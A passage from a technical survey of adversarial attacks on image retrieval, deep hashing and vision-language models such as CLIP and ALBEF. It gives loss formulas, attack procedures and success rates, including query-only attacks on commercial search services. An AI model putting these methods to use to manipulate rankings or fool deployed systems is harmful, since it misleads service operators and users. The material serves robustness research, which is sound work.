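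The attack fails almost completely on an unknown network. Images optimised on AlexNet and ResNet-18 together lowered the mAP on VGG16 from 54.0 to 6.6, so they retrieved hardly any of the target's results. The embedding attacks on commercial captioners in the previous section transferred much better, but they used larger surrogates and random crops, and only had to produce a similar description.

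Tolias and colleagues present the attack mainly as a way to protect privacy. Someone could check whether a search engine has indexed a personal or copyrighted photograph without uploading it. But the service still computes an embedding close to the photograph's and returns similar pictures, so anyone who inspects the results can guess what the user was looking for. The user also has to know which network the service runs, and most services don't publish this.

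### One perturbation for every query

All the attacks above optimise a separate perturbation for each image. In *Universal Perturbation Attack Against Image Retrieval*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) looked for a single pattern that ruins the results of any query, and compared three losses.

The first treats retrieval as classification. It groups the training images into clusters, trains a classifier to recognise them, and pushes each image out of its own cluster. The second uses a reversed triplet loss to move the perturbed image away from images in its own cluster and towards images in the farthest one.

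The third acts on the whole ranking through NDCG, a common score for ranked lists. An image with relevance rating $y$ at position $i$ adds $(2^{y}-1)/\log_2(i+1)$ to the score before it is scaled to at most 1. An image with a rating of 3 adds 7 in first place but only 3.5 in third. NDCG depends only on the order of the images, so, like the rank, it offers no useful gradient. Li, Ji and colleagues work around this by calculating, for pairs of images in the list, how much NDCG would change if the two swapped places. They weight the gradient of the difference between the two images' distances by this change, so a pair near the top counts for more than one far down. Their ideal ranking is the original order of the clusters in reverse.

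They measured the damage as the share of the original retrieval score that the attack removed, averaged over several sets of landmark photographs. The results for GeM pooling were:

| Network | Cluster labels | Triplets | Whole ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 54.1% | 56.9% |
| VGG16 | 57.6% | 62.6% | 63.7% |
| ResNet-101 | 23.8% | 66.7% | 68.5% |

Replacing labels with distances made a large difference on ResNet-101, where one pattern cut the mAP on Oxford landmarks from 86.2 to 31.7. Going from triplets to the whole ranking added at most 4 percentage points on any of the six systems in the study, so the simpler triplet loss accounts for most of the attack's effect.

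Resizing matters here too. At each training step, Li, Ji and colleagues resize the image to a random size and stretch the pattern to fit. With sizes between 256 and 1,024 pixels, the pattern for AlexNet removed 56.9% of the score, compared with 16.9% for a pattern trained at a fixed 362 pixels and 24.7% for one trained at a fixed 1,024 pixels.

The patterns transferred well between systems that shared a network and differed only in pooling, removing 35–68% of the score. Between different networks, they removed only 8–24%. They still transferred better than the disguised queries, which failed almost completely on VGG16. This is presumably because ruining a list is easier than reproducing another one. These networks date from 2012 to 2015, so the rates may be different for newer encoders.

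A universal pattern can also raise or lower candidates in a ranking, but it is weaker than a perturbation made for one image. On MNIST, Zhou and colleagues found a pattern that raised candidates from 50% to 18.5% of the way down the ranking when added to images they hadn't used to compute it. Individual perturbations raised them to 2.1%. When the aim was to lower candidates, the universal pattern moved them only to 9.4%, compared with 93.9% for individual perturbations.

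### Rearranging the top results

A seller may not need a large change in rank. If five similar products fill the first five places, their order can affect how many customers click on each. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking*, perturb the query so that chosen candidates appear in an order the attacker specifies. For candidates $c_1, \dots, c_k$ in the desired order, the loss has one term for each pair:

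$$L_{\mathrm{order}} = \sum_{i<j} \max\big(0,\; d(q+\delta, c_i) - d(q+\delta, c_j)\big)$$

Some orders are impossible. Suppose three candidates lie on a line at 0, 1 and 2, and the attacker wants the order 0, 2, 1. The query would have to lie below 1 to be closer to 0 than to 2, and above 1.5 to be closer to 2 than to 1. In such cases the attack can put only some of the pairs in the right order. The researchers therefore report Kendall's $\tau$ rather than a success rate. It is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from −1 to 1, and a random order scores 0 on average.

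With full access to the model and a budget of 4, the attack on the top five product photographs reached a $\tau$ of 0.448, so about 72% of the pairs were in the desired order. For the top 25, $\tau$ was only 0.169. Both results used a loss that keeps the chosen candidates near the top. Without it, $\tau$ for the top five rose to 0.932, but their average position fell to about 974th, too low for their order to matter.

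### Learning from a list without scores

A public search engine usually returns a list of images without distances and cuts it off after a fixed number. An attacker who sees only this list can't compute any of the losses above, but can either turn the list into a score and try to improve that score, or use the list to train a surrogate model.

For the order attack, Zhou and colleagues adapt Kendall's $\tau$ to a truncated list. A pair scores +1 if it is in the right order and −1 if it is in the wrong order or if either candidate is missing from the list. Suppose the attacker wants the order C, A, B and the system returns A, C, X, B, Y. The pairs C–B and A–B are right and C–A is wrong, so the average is 1/3. If the next perturbation pushes B off the list, all three pairs score −1, and the average falls to −1.

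This score has no gradient, but the attacker can estimate a direction by adding small random changes to the image and seeing which ones improve the score. In tests with 1,000 queries per image and 50 visible results, this method reached a $\tau$ of about 0.29 on the top five product photographs, compared with 0.22 for independent random perturbations. When only the five chosen places were visible, the best score was 0.19. A larger budget often made the attack worse because it pushed the candidates off the list.

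Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *QAIR*, want to empty the list of its original results. Counting how many remain would give a poor signal, since the number often stays the same after a small change. They instead give each position a weight that drops by about half from one place to the next, and multiply an image's weight in the original list by its weight in the new one. With $K$ visible results,

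$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \omega_i\, \omega_{\mathrm{new}(i)}, \qquad \omega_i = \frac{2^{K-i}-1}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\,(2^{K-j}-1)}$$

where $\mathrm{new}(i)$ is the new position of the image that was in place $i$. Images that have left the list add nothing. For a list of four, the weights are 7/11, 3/11, 1/11 and 0. If the original results were A, B, C, D, the loss starts at (49 + 9 + 1)/121 = 0.49. The new list X, A, Y, B lowers it to 21/121 = 0.17, and X, Y, A, B to 7/121 = 0.06. A simple count would be 2 in both cases and would miss the improvement. The formula does have a gap: the last place has a weight of zero, so the loss can reach zero while an original result is still there.

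Random directions waste many queries, so QAIR takes its directions from a surrogate model that the attacker trains on the search engine's results. A list that ranks image A above image B implies that A is closer to the query, which is the kind of comparison a triplet loss needs. To collect these lists, QAIR submits one random image, selects ten images spread evenly over the results, and submits those. It repeats this twice more, selecting ten images from each new list, for a total of 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 queries. The attacker can then reuse the surrogate for every image. The attack computes a gradient on the surrogate, tests on the real system whether a step in that direction changes the loss, and moves forwards or backwards accordingly.

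The universal attack of Li, Ji and colleagues trains its surrogate in a similar way, but assumes that the attacker knows the network's architecture. The surrogate first learns the rough order of the list from images spread across it, then refines the order at the top. On VGG16, a pattern computed on this surrogate cut the retrieval score by 44.7%. The cut was 28.9% with a pattern computed on the public network that the system's developers had started from, and 63.7% with full access to the system's weights.

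All three groups also tested a commercial service, with results that are hard to compare:

| Attack | Service | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| QAIR | Bing Visual Search | 98% success with 33 queries per image on average |
| Universal perturbation | Google Images | 62.85% of the original results missing, over 100 images |
| Order attack, top 10 | JD SnapShop, a Chinese shopping service | Mean $\tau$ of 0.187 with a budget of 1 |
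| Order attack, top 25 | JD SnapShop | Mean $\tau$ of 0.039 with a budget of 1 |

A $\tau$ of 0.187 means that about 59% of the pairs were in the desired order, compared with 50% by chance. For the top 25, the attack did barely better than chance. It had only 100 queries per image because the service allowed each user 500 a day. In its worst attempt on the top ten, it made the order considerably worse ($\tau$ = −0.511). The figure for Google Images has no comparison with random noise of the same strength, so any small change to the picture might have removed some of the results. Still, removing results from a list seems much easier than putting them in a chosen order. The experiments with full access to the model also suggest this.

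## Attacking search by binary codes

A large gallery takes less space to store and less computation to search if the system reduces each embedding to a short string of bits, called a hash code. Embeddings of 512 numbers at four bytes each take up about 205 GB for 100 million images, while 64-bit codes take up 0.8 GB. The system compares two codes by their Hamming distance, the number of bits in which they differ.

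Deep hashing trains a network $f$ with one output for each of the $K$ bits and keeps only the signs of the outputs:

$$b = \mathrm{sign}(f(x)) \in \{-1,+1\}^K, \qquad d_H(b,b') = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(K - b^{\top}b'\big)$$

The examples below write the bits as 1 and 0 instead of +1 and −1.

### Why the bits have no gradient

If a perturbation lowers an output from 0.8 to 0.7, the bit is still 1 and the Hamming distance stays the same. The sign function has a slope of zero everywhere except at zero, where it jumps and its slope is undefined. Gradient descent therefore gets no information from it, just as it gets none from a rank.

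Developers face the same problem when they train the network. They usually replace the sign with the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), a smooth S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, and attackers do the same. They use $\tanh(\alpha f)$, where $\alpha$ sets how steep the curve is. Its slope, $\alpha\,(1-\tanh^2(\alpha f))$, almost vanishes when the output is far from zero, and the bit is then called saturated. Saturated bits are common because training pushes the outputs towards the flat ends of the curve, so that rounding them to bits loses little.

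Suppose a photograph of a dog has the four-bit code 0110:

| Bit | Output | Value | Slope with $\alpha = 1$ | Slope with $\alpha = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.098 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.099 |
| 4 | −4.0 | 0 | 0.0013 | 0.086 |

Bit 1 has nearly 700 times as much influence on the gradient as bit 4 when $\alpha = 1$, but almost the same influence when $\alpha = 0.1$. However, the flatter curve at $\alpha = 0.1$ approximates a bit poorly, because it still rewards the attack for pushing outputs that already have the right sign further from zero. *Targeted Attack for Deep Hashing based Retrieval* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2020) therefore keeps $\alpha$ at 0.1 for 1,000 steps and then raises it in stages to 1.

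A saturated bit can still be hard to flip even when the gradient is usable. Bit 4's output has to rise from −4.0 to above zero. A perturbation that only raises it to −0.5 may use much of its budget on this bit without changing the Hamming distance.

### Moving a query away from its own code

The first attack on deep hashing was HAG, which Yang, Liu and colleagues (2018) presented in *Adversarial Examples for Hamming Space Search*. It is untargeted and makes the query's new code as different as possible from its old code $b$:

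$$\min_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{K}\, b^{\top} \tanh\big(\alpha f(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

If the attack flips every bit, a candidate at distance $D$ from the query moves to distance $K-D$, so the whole ranking reverses. In the example, the dog's code would become 1001, and a candidate at distance 1 would move to distance 3.

In Bai and colleagues' tests on ImageNet with 32-bit codes, HAG cut the mAP from 62.7 to 5.0 on a 0–100 scale. Random noise of the same strength cut it only to 62.5.

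HAG uses only the query's own code. *A Smart Adversarial Attack on Deep Hashing Based Image Retrieval* criticises earlier attacks for this and for wasting part of the perturbation. Its method, SDHA, also moves the query away from other relevant images. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable and Efficient Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Deep Hashing-Based Retrieval*, also use irrelevant images. Their attack, PgA, builds a code representing what the query should find, then moves the query away from it. Each bit of this code is set by a vote in which relevant images count for their own value and irrelevant images count against theirs. During the attack, PgA gives more weight to bits that haven't flipped yet and drops a bit from the loss once its output is well past zero.

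The table shows the mAP for 32-bit codes with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale:

| Query | Flickr-25K | NUS-WIDE | COCO | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 81.4 | 76.7 | 57.9 | |
| HAG | 24.4 | 14.3 | 13.6 | 0.6 |
| SDHA | 19.6 | 15.4 | 12.4 | 1.7 |
| PgA | 15.2 | 11.5 | 9.4 | 0.04 |

### Aiming at an anchor code

In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the query to return images of a chosen class, such as cats. Bai and colleagues take several pictures of the class and build a target code, called the anchor code, from the majority value of each bit in their codes. The attacker could instead copy the code of one cat picture, much as the disguised queries of Tolias and colleagues copy the embedding of one target, but that picture may be an atypical cat whose code is far from the others.

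| | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Bit 4 | Total distance to the three cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Cat B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Cat C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Anchor | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

No code has a smaller total distance to the three cats than the anchor. The total is the number of disagreements, counted bit by bit. At bit 1, a value of 1 disagrees with one cat and a value of 0 disagrees with two. Each bit can be chosen independently, so the anchor, which takes the majority value at every bit, has the lowest total. The anchor doesn't have to be the code of a real picture, and in this example it isn't.

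To turn the dog's code 0110 into the anchor 1011, the attack must flip bits 1, 2 and 4 and leave bit 3 alone. With $h_a$ for the anchor, it solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; -\frac{1}{K}\, h_a^{\top} \tanh\big(\alpha f(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Bai and colleagues attacked 100 ImageNet queries with a budget of about 8 on the 0–255 scale and built each anchor from nine images. They measured success as the mAP that results when images of the target class count as correct:

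| Query | Correct class | 16 bits | 32 bits | 48 bits | 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Original | 51.0 | 62.7 | 67.8 | 70.1 |
| Clean | Target | 3.8 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Aimed at one target image | Target | 44.4 | 58.3 | 62.5 | 65.6 |
| Aimed at the anchor | Target | 63.7 | 77.8 | 82.3 | 82.1 |

The attacked queries retrieved images of the target class more reliably than clean queries retrieved images of their own class, presumably because the anchor lies in the middle of its class and an ordinary photograph often doesn't. Three images were enough to build an anchor with this effect. The attack also worked on ten classes that the hashing model hadn't seen in training, though less well (52.2 with 64-bit codes).

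With 64-bit codes on NUS-WIDE, a collection of web photographs, the anchor raised the score for the target from 38.7 for clean queries to 88.8. The high starting score makes the final score less impressive. Photographs in this collection can have several labels, so many retrieved photographs probably fit the target by chance.

Later targeted attacks still use a representative code but compute the code or the perturbation differently. *Prototype-supervised Adversarial Network for Targeted Attack of Deep Hashing* (2021) trains one network to produce the code and another to produce the perturbed image in a single pass. *DiffHash* (2025) uses a text-guided diffusion model, a kind of image generator.

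### Separating images from their texts

Cross-modal hashing gives images and texts codes in the same space, so either can serve as the query. *Cross-Modal Learning with Adversarial Samples* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2019) presented the first attack on such a system, CMLA, which perturbs either kind of query. A search with a perturbed photograph should no longer return matching texts, but it should still return matching photographs. The researchers added the second condition because an operator could easily detect a query that fails in both searches.

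The loss for this comes from the way these models learn. For two codes, let $s$ be half their inner product, and let $S$ be 1 if the items match and 0 if they don't. The usual training loss is

$$\ell(s, S) = \log(1+e^{s}) - S\,s$$

which is low when matching items have similar codes and other items don't. For a perturbed photograph, CMLA minimises $\ell(-s, S)$ over its pairs with texts and $\ell(s, S)$ over its pairs with photographs, plus a penalty on the size of the perturbation. Reversing the sign of $s$ turns the training goal around. A matching text with $s = 2$ has a training loss of 0.13 but a reversed loss of 2.13, and the attack can lower the latter to 0.13 by moving $s$ to −2.

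The table gives the mAP for two hashing models with 32-bit codes:

| Dataset | Model | Photograph finds texts, clean | Attacked | Text finds photographs, clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRFlickr-25K | DCMH | 74.9 | 52.1 | 79.7 | 56.1 |
| MIRFlickr-25K | SSAH | 80.5 | 66.5 | 80.5 | 58.9 |
| NUS-WIDE | DCMH | 60.7 | 45.7 | 61.4 | 37.1 |
| NUS-WIDE | SSAH | 66.0 | 46.0 | 67.7 | 35.1 |

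The second condition makes the attack weaker. Without it, perturbed queries did 15.7% and 9.3% more damage in the two directions on MIRFlickr-25K. But the mAP for photograph-to-photograph search then fell from 67.4 to 42.0, so the attack would have been easier to notice.

The results for text queries are less realistic than those for photographs. These models represent a text as a list with one number for each word in a vocabulary of 1,000 or more, and CMLA adds small amounts to these numbers. Each number is supposed to show only whether a word is present, so the altered list doesn't match any real sentence, and the attack works only if the attacker can submit the list directly.

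*Adversarial Attack on Deep Cross-Modal Hamming Retrieval* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2021) presents AACH, which, unlike CMLA, doesn't need the model's weights. AACH queries the target to build a surrogate model, then uses triplets to push the perturbed item away from matching items in the other modality and towards non-matching ones. The triplets break the similarity between images and texts, but include nothing to protect searches within one modality.

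Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *BACH*, do without a surrogate. They submit 500 image-text pairs and take the text with the closest code to the photograph as the match and the one with the farthest code as the non-match. Like the order attack on rankings, BACH estimates a direction from small random changes to the photograph. They also reran the two earlier attacks on photographs searching for texts, again with 32-bit codes:

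| Dataset | Model | Clean | CMLA | AACH | BACH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRFlickr-25K | DCMH | 74 | 52 | 63 | 62 |
| MIRFlickr-25K | PRDH | 78 | 60 | 62 | 61 |
| MIRFlickr-25K | SSAH | 68 | 60 | 56 | 61 |
| MIRFlickr-25K | CMHH | 75 | 56 | 65 | 58 |
| NUS-WIDE | DCMH | 66 | 46 | 44 | 44 |
| NUS-WIDE | PRDH | 64 | 40 | 50 | 49 |
| NUS-WIDE | SSAH | 51 | 36 | 40 | 41 |
| NUS-WIDE | CMHH | 60 | 33 | 41 | 40 |

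Zhang, Zhou and colleagues conclude that BACH is stronger than AACH, but most of the differences in score are a single point. Such a small difference means little, because BACH's score for PRDH on NUS-WIDE is 49 in this comparison and 42 in another of their experiments.

On MIRFlickr-25K, an mAP of about 60 after an attack may be little better than chance. Two items count as a match if they share any of 24 labels, so even a random ranking scores well above zero. Across five models and four code lengths, BACH reduced scores from 64–78 to 59–64, a narrow range that we would expect if the attacked rankings were close to random. Results for image search on CIFAR-10 support this interpretation. The dataset has ten classes of equal size, so a random ranking should score about 10, and BACH reduced scores from 46–88 to 10–16. CMLA's lower scores are possible because an attack can do worse than chance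 by moving matching items to the end of the list.

### Do coarse codes protect a system?

Rounding to bits could make a system more robust, since a change that flips no bit has no effect. If this mattered much, shorter codes should be harder to attack than longer ones, but Wang and colleagues' results show no such pattern. On Flickr-25K, PgA reduced the mAP to 15.7 with 16 bits and 15.0 with 64 bits. On COCO, the figures were 9.9 and 10.3. Attacking the same network with and without rounding would be a more direct test, but these experiments only compare hashing models with one another.

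Rounding can even help the attacker. If the perturbed dog's outputs are 0.2, −0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, its code is 1011, and its distance to the anchor is zero. Each output only needs the right sign, whereas an attack on an ordinary embedding would have to match the values themselves.

When an attacker has the model's weights, binary codes mainly hide the gradient, and using tanh restores it. Defensive distillation failed to protect classifiers for much the same reason. The early attacks used long optimisation to get around saturation, but this is largely unnecessary on undefended models. HAG normally takes 2,000 steps, but when Wang and colleagues gave it only 20 PGD steps, it lowered the mAP on Flickr-25K to 25.0, compared with 24.4 for the full version.

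A weak attack can also make a hashing model look safer than it is. On a model trained to resist perturbations, HAG lowered mAP from 73.3 on clean inputs to 45.6, while PgA lowered it to 33.8.

Rounding may be a bigger obstacle for an attacker who can only query the system. A small random change usually flips no bit, so the attacker learns nothing about which direction to take. BACH seems to overcome this, but its loss formula uses the network's outputs before rounding, which a real service is unlikely to reveal. It also needs about 40,000 queries per image, since it tries 50 random directions in each of 800 steps. A search engine that returns only a list of results would give the attacker even less information. AACH avoids the problem by computing its gradients on the surrogate.

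Other coarse codes, such as product quantization, have the same weakness. Product quantization cuts an embedding into pieces and replaces each with the nearest entry from a fixed table. Choosing the nearest entry has no useful gradient either, but *Adversarial Examples Generation for Deep Product Quantization Networks on Image Retrieval* avoids this problem by changing the network's probabilities of assigning each piece to each entry.

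The codes can at least help reveal an attack. *Unsupervised Multi-Criteria Adversarial Detection in Deep Image Retrieval* (2023) proposes three criteria for spotting perturbed queries. Two are thresholds on Hamming distance and quantization loss, which is the gap between the network's outputs and the bits they become. This gap is large when an output has barely crossed zero. Checking queries doesn't help if the attacker has tampered with the training images instead, a threat that *Clean Image May be Dangerous* (2025) examines.

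Perturbations for hashing models often fail to transfer to other models. In *Frequency Domain Adversarial Attacks on Deep Cross-Modal Hashing*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) cite a study of targeted attacks in which transfer typically succeeded less than 1% of the time. The results for AACH suggest that merely spoiling a search is much easier, even without access to the model's weights. Zhou and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to perturbations that fit the surrogate too closely. Hashing models mostly encode low frequencies, such as rough shapes and dominant colours, so the part of the perturbation budget used on fine patterns has little effect. Their attack, FACH, combines gradients from several models to find the low frequencies that all of them are sensitive to, and concentrates the perturbation there. They report that it transfers considerably better than earlier attacks.

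## Attacking image-text retrieval in vision-language models

Vision-language models such as CLIP also place images and texts in a shared space, but without rounding the embeddings to bits. They can be used for text retrieval, where an image is the query and captions are the results, and for image retrieval, where the roles are reversed. An attacker can therefore change the pixels of an image, the words of a caption, or both.

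### Aligned and fused models

CLIP is an aligned model, with one encoder for images and one for texts, and ranks candidates by the similarity of the two embeddings. ALBEF and TCL are fused models, which add a third encoder that combines an image and a text into a single multimodal embedding and gives the pair a matching score. Scoring every possible pair this way would be slow, so these models first shortlist candidates by comparing the separate embeddings, then rank only the shortlist with the third encoder.

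An attack on CLIP can act only on the separate embeddings, while an attack on ALBEF or TCL can also act on the multimodal one. In each case, the attacker can aim at the summary vector that a transformer produces for the whole input, or at the full set of vectors for all patches and words. Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, compared these options on ALBEF with full access to its weights. They used Flickr30K, with a test set of 1,000 photographs and five captions for each, and allowed a pixel budget of 2 on the 0–255 scale and one changed word per caption. The table shows their success rates for text retrieval at R@1:

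| Input changed | Separate, summary | Separate, full | Multimodal, summary | Multimodal, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption | 10.1 | 7.3 | 13.7 | 7.7 |
| Image | 48.7 | 59.2 | 20.5 | 60.0 |
| Both | 64.8 | 66.4 | 35.9 | 65.7 |

Attacking the multimodal embedding works no better than attacking the separate image and text embeddings, even though the multimodal embedding determines the final ranking. This is because the multimodal encoder scores only the shortlisted captions, so an attack can succeed by keeping the correct caption off the shortlist. The multimodal embedding matters more in visual entailment, where the model decides whether a picture supports a sentence and there is no shortlist. When Zhang and colleagues changed both the picture and the sentence in this task, attacking the full multimodal embedding succeeded on 52.7% of pairs, compared with 39.5% for the separate embeddings.

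### Why separate perturbations can cancel out

Changing both inputs was the strongest option in every column of the table, but the two changes can work against each other. Suppose an image's embedding is at (0, 0) and its caption's embedding is at (0.2, 0). One attack moves the image to (0, 1), and another, computed independently, moves the caption to (0.2, 0.9). Both are far from where they started, but they are only 0.22 apart, so they still match. If the caption had moved to (0.2, −0.9) instead, the distance would be 1.91.

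In a fused model, the changes to the image and the text both shift the same multimodal embedding. Two shifts of length 1 at an angle of 150 degrees add up to a shift of only 0.52, less than either produces alone. At 60 degrees, they add up to 1.73. Zhang and colleagues measured these angles and found that they ranged from 0 to 180 degrees when the image and text were attacked independently.

Their method, Co-Attack, changes the caption first, because words are discrete and hard to optimise together with pixels. It selects the new word with BERT-Attack, a method from text classification:

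1. Hide each word of the caption in turn and measure how much the caption's embedding changes. The word with the largest effect is the one to replace.
2. Ask BERT, a language model that fills gaps in sentences, for ten candidates that fit the position.
3. Try each candidate and keep the one that moves the embedding furthest.

Co-Attack then perturbs the image with the altered caption $t'$ held fixed. It measures the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

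$$D(p, q) = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

which is zero when two probability distributions are equal and grows as they differ. An embedding isn't a probability distribution, but a softmax can turn it into one. With $f_I$ and $f_T$ for the image and text encoders, the attack on an aligned model solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(f_I(x+\delta),\, f_I(x)\big) + \alpha\, D\big(f_I(x+\delta),\, f_T(t')\big)$$

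The first term moves the image away from its old embedding, and the second moves it away from the altered caption, which keeps the image and caption embeddings from moving together. The second term also helps the attack start, because the first divergence is at its minimum of zero at the clean image and so has zero gradient there. For fused models, the first term compares the multimodal embedding of the altered pair with that of the clean image and altered caption, and the second compares it with that of the original pair. Zhang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 3, but any value from 1 to 5 worked about equally well.

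Visual entailment gives the clearest evidence that independent changes to the image and text can cancel out. On ALBEF, perturbing only the image succeeded on 77.3% of pairs, perturbing both inputs independently on 70.6%, and Co-Attack on 79.3%. In retrieval, Co-Attack did not always improve on independent perturbation. On Flickr30K, it raised the success rate for text retrieval at R@1 from 64.0% to 73.8% for CLIP and from 65.7% to 70.6% for ALBEF, but on COCO the rate for ALBEF fell from 60.5% to 58.8%.

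These retrieval figures are probably drops in recall, in percentage points, rather than attack success rates. Co-Attack's figure for image retrieval on CLIP is 58.1 at R@1 and 77.4 at R@10. A success rate would normally be lower at R@10, because it is harder to push an image out of the top ten than out of first place. A drop in recall can be larger at R@10 because clean recall is higher there. Other researchers who reran Co-Attack on CLIP reported a success rate of 93.3% for text retrieval at R@1, rather than 73.8%.

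### One image, several captions

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023) report that rerun in *Set-level Guidance Attack*, which they describe as the first study of how attacks transfer between vision-language models. Co-Attack transferred badly. When computed on ALBEF, it succeeded on 77.2% of text retrieval queries against ALBEF itself but only 15.2% against TCL, which has the same architecture but different weights.

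They traced many of these failures to the captions that the attack had not used. In text retrieval, an image query counts as correct if any of its five captions ranks first, so the attack has to keep all five out of first place, but Co-Attack uses only one caption for each image. Of the images that no longer matched any of their captions on ALBEF, about half matched one of the unused captions on TCL.

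Suppose a photograph has three captions and the most similar wrong caption has a similarity of 0.40. The perturbation loses some of its effect on the second model, where each correct caption gains 0.08:

| Attack and model | Caption A | Caption B | Caption C | Top result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aimed at A, surrogate | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.35 | Wrong caption |
| Aimed at A, second model | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.43 | Caption C |
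| Aimed at all three, surrogate | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 | Wrong caption |
| Aimed at all three, second model | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.32 | Wrong caption |

The set-level guidance attack (SGA) has three steps:

1. Replace one word in each of the image's captions, so that each altered caption $t'_i$ is as dissimilar from the clean image as possible.
2. Resize the image to five scales, from half to one and a half times its size, and add a little noise. Use PGD to find one perturbation that moves all five versions away from all the altered captions.
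3. Go back to the original captions and choose the replacement words again, this time to make the captions dissimilar from the perturbed image.

With $g(x, s)$ for the image resized by the factor $s$, the second step solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; \sum_{i}\sum_{s} \cos\big(f_T(t'_i),\; f_I(g(x+\delta, s))\big)$$

The different sizes have the same purpose as the random crops in the attacks on captioners.

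Lu and colleagues computed all perturbations in the next table on ALBEF, with a pixel budget of 2 and one changed word per caption. The figures are percentage success rates for text retrieval at R@1. CLIP-ViT uses a vision transformer as its image encoder, and CLIP-CNN uses a convolutional network.

| Attack | ALBEF (white-box) | TCL | CLIP-ViT | CLIP-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image only (PGD) | 52.5 | 3.1 | 9.0 | 10.3 |
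| Caption only (BERT-Attack) | 11.6 | 12.6 | 29.3 | 32.7 |
| Both, separately | 65.7 | 17.6 | 31.2 | 32.8 |
| Co-Attack | 77.2 | 15.2 | 23.6 | 25.1 |
| SGA | 97.2 | 45.4 | 33.4 | 34.9 |

The SGA paper reports that, for attacks transferred from ALBEF to TCL, SGA improves on the best earlier method by 9.78 to 30.21 percentage points. The upper figure is SGA's result in the table (45.42%) minus Co-Attack's (15.21%). Perturbing the image and text separately did slightly better than Co-Attack on TCL, and SGA beat that approach by 27.8 points.

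SGA's advantage nearly disappears on CLIP. Replacing one word, without changing the image, succeeded on 29.3% of queries for CLIP-ViT, only four percentage points below SGA. Co-Attack did worse than the word replacement alone. Perturbing the image contributes most to the attack's success on the surrogate, but changing the text contributes most on a different kind of model. This is because an image perturbation is fitted to the encoder that the attacker used, while a changed word affects any model that can read the caption.

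These tests also assume that the attacker can change both the query and the correct answers in the gallery, but a user who submits a photograph controls only the query. Lu and colleagues report that SGA remained stronger than the other attacks when the attacker perturbed only the query.

### What the later attacks add

Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *On Success and Simplicity*, reran the older attacks alongside three successors to SGA, including their own. The test is the same as in the last table, with ALBEF as the surrogate:

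| Attack | TCL | CLIP-ViT | CLIP-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption only (BERT-Attack) | 12.8 | 29.2 | 32.6 |
| Co-Attack (2022) | 18.7 | 29.6 | 32.4 |
| SGA (2023) | 45.8 | 32.4 | 35.1 |
| DRA (2024) | 48.2 | 36.7 | 39.6 |
| SA-AET (2025) | 54.7 | 37.8 | 45.4 |
| SimVLA (2026) | 63.7 | 52.5 | 56.7 |

DRA and SA-AET vary the images that guide the attack. SA-AET, an extension of DRA, samples them from a triangle whose corners are the clean image, the previous perturbed image and the current one. It also compares images and texts in a space that leaves out redundant dimensions. The two methods added about 5 points to SGA's success rate on CLIP-ViT.

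SimVLA, by Ren and colleagues, gained nearly 15 points more, mostly by choosing a better word to replace. BERT-Attack picks the word that matters most to the caption, without considering the image. In "a dog catches a ball for its owner", this could be "owner", even if the image shows only the dog and the ball. SimVLA hides each word in turn and compares the remaining caption with the average embedding of four noisy copies of the image. It replaces the word whose absence makes the caption fit the image least, here perhaps "dog". Before perturbing the image, it also removes the word that matters least to the image, so that the perturbation isn't aimed at that word.

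When SimVLA did not use the image to choose the word, its success rate on CLIP-ViT fell from 52.5% to 41.6%. Removing the unimportant word shifted the rate by only about one point, and changing the optimiser shifted it by about two.

SimVLA also leaves out SGA's third step, which chooses the words again. Ren and colleagues argue that this step fits the attack too closely to the surrogate, and their results for SGA support this. Without the step, the altered pairs were slightly more similar on ALBEF, but the success rate on CLIP-ViT rose from 32.4% to 35.7%. Leaving it out also helps DRA on average, but SA-AET's average over the twelve results they report falls slightly, although they conclude that all three older methods benefit on average.

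Other recent methods change how the attack transforms the image or computes its loss. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability in Visual-Language Pre-training Models* (2025) introduced the local shuffle and sample-based attack (LSSA). It beat SGA by 14.75 points for text retrieval when transferred from ALBEF to TCL, but by only 3 to 6 points when transferred from ALBEF to the two CLIP models. *GLEAM* (Liu, Ouyang and Cui, 2025) combines transformations of the whole image with changes to smaller regions. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) tries to correct for the part of the attack that fits only the surrogate model.

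*Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction* criticises earlier attacks for using only matching image-text pairs. However, Ren and colleagues found that adding non-matching pairs through a triplet loss and a similar loss mainly raised success on the surrogate model.

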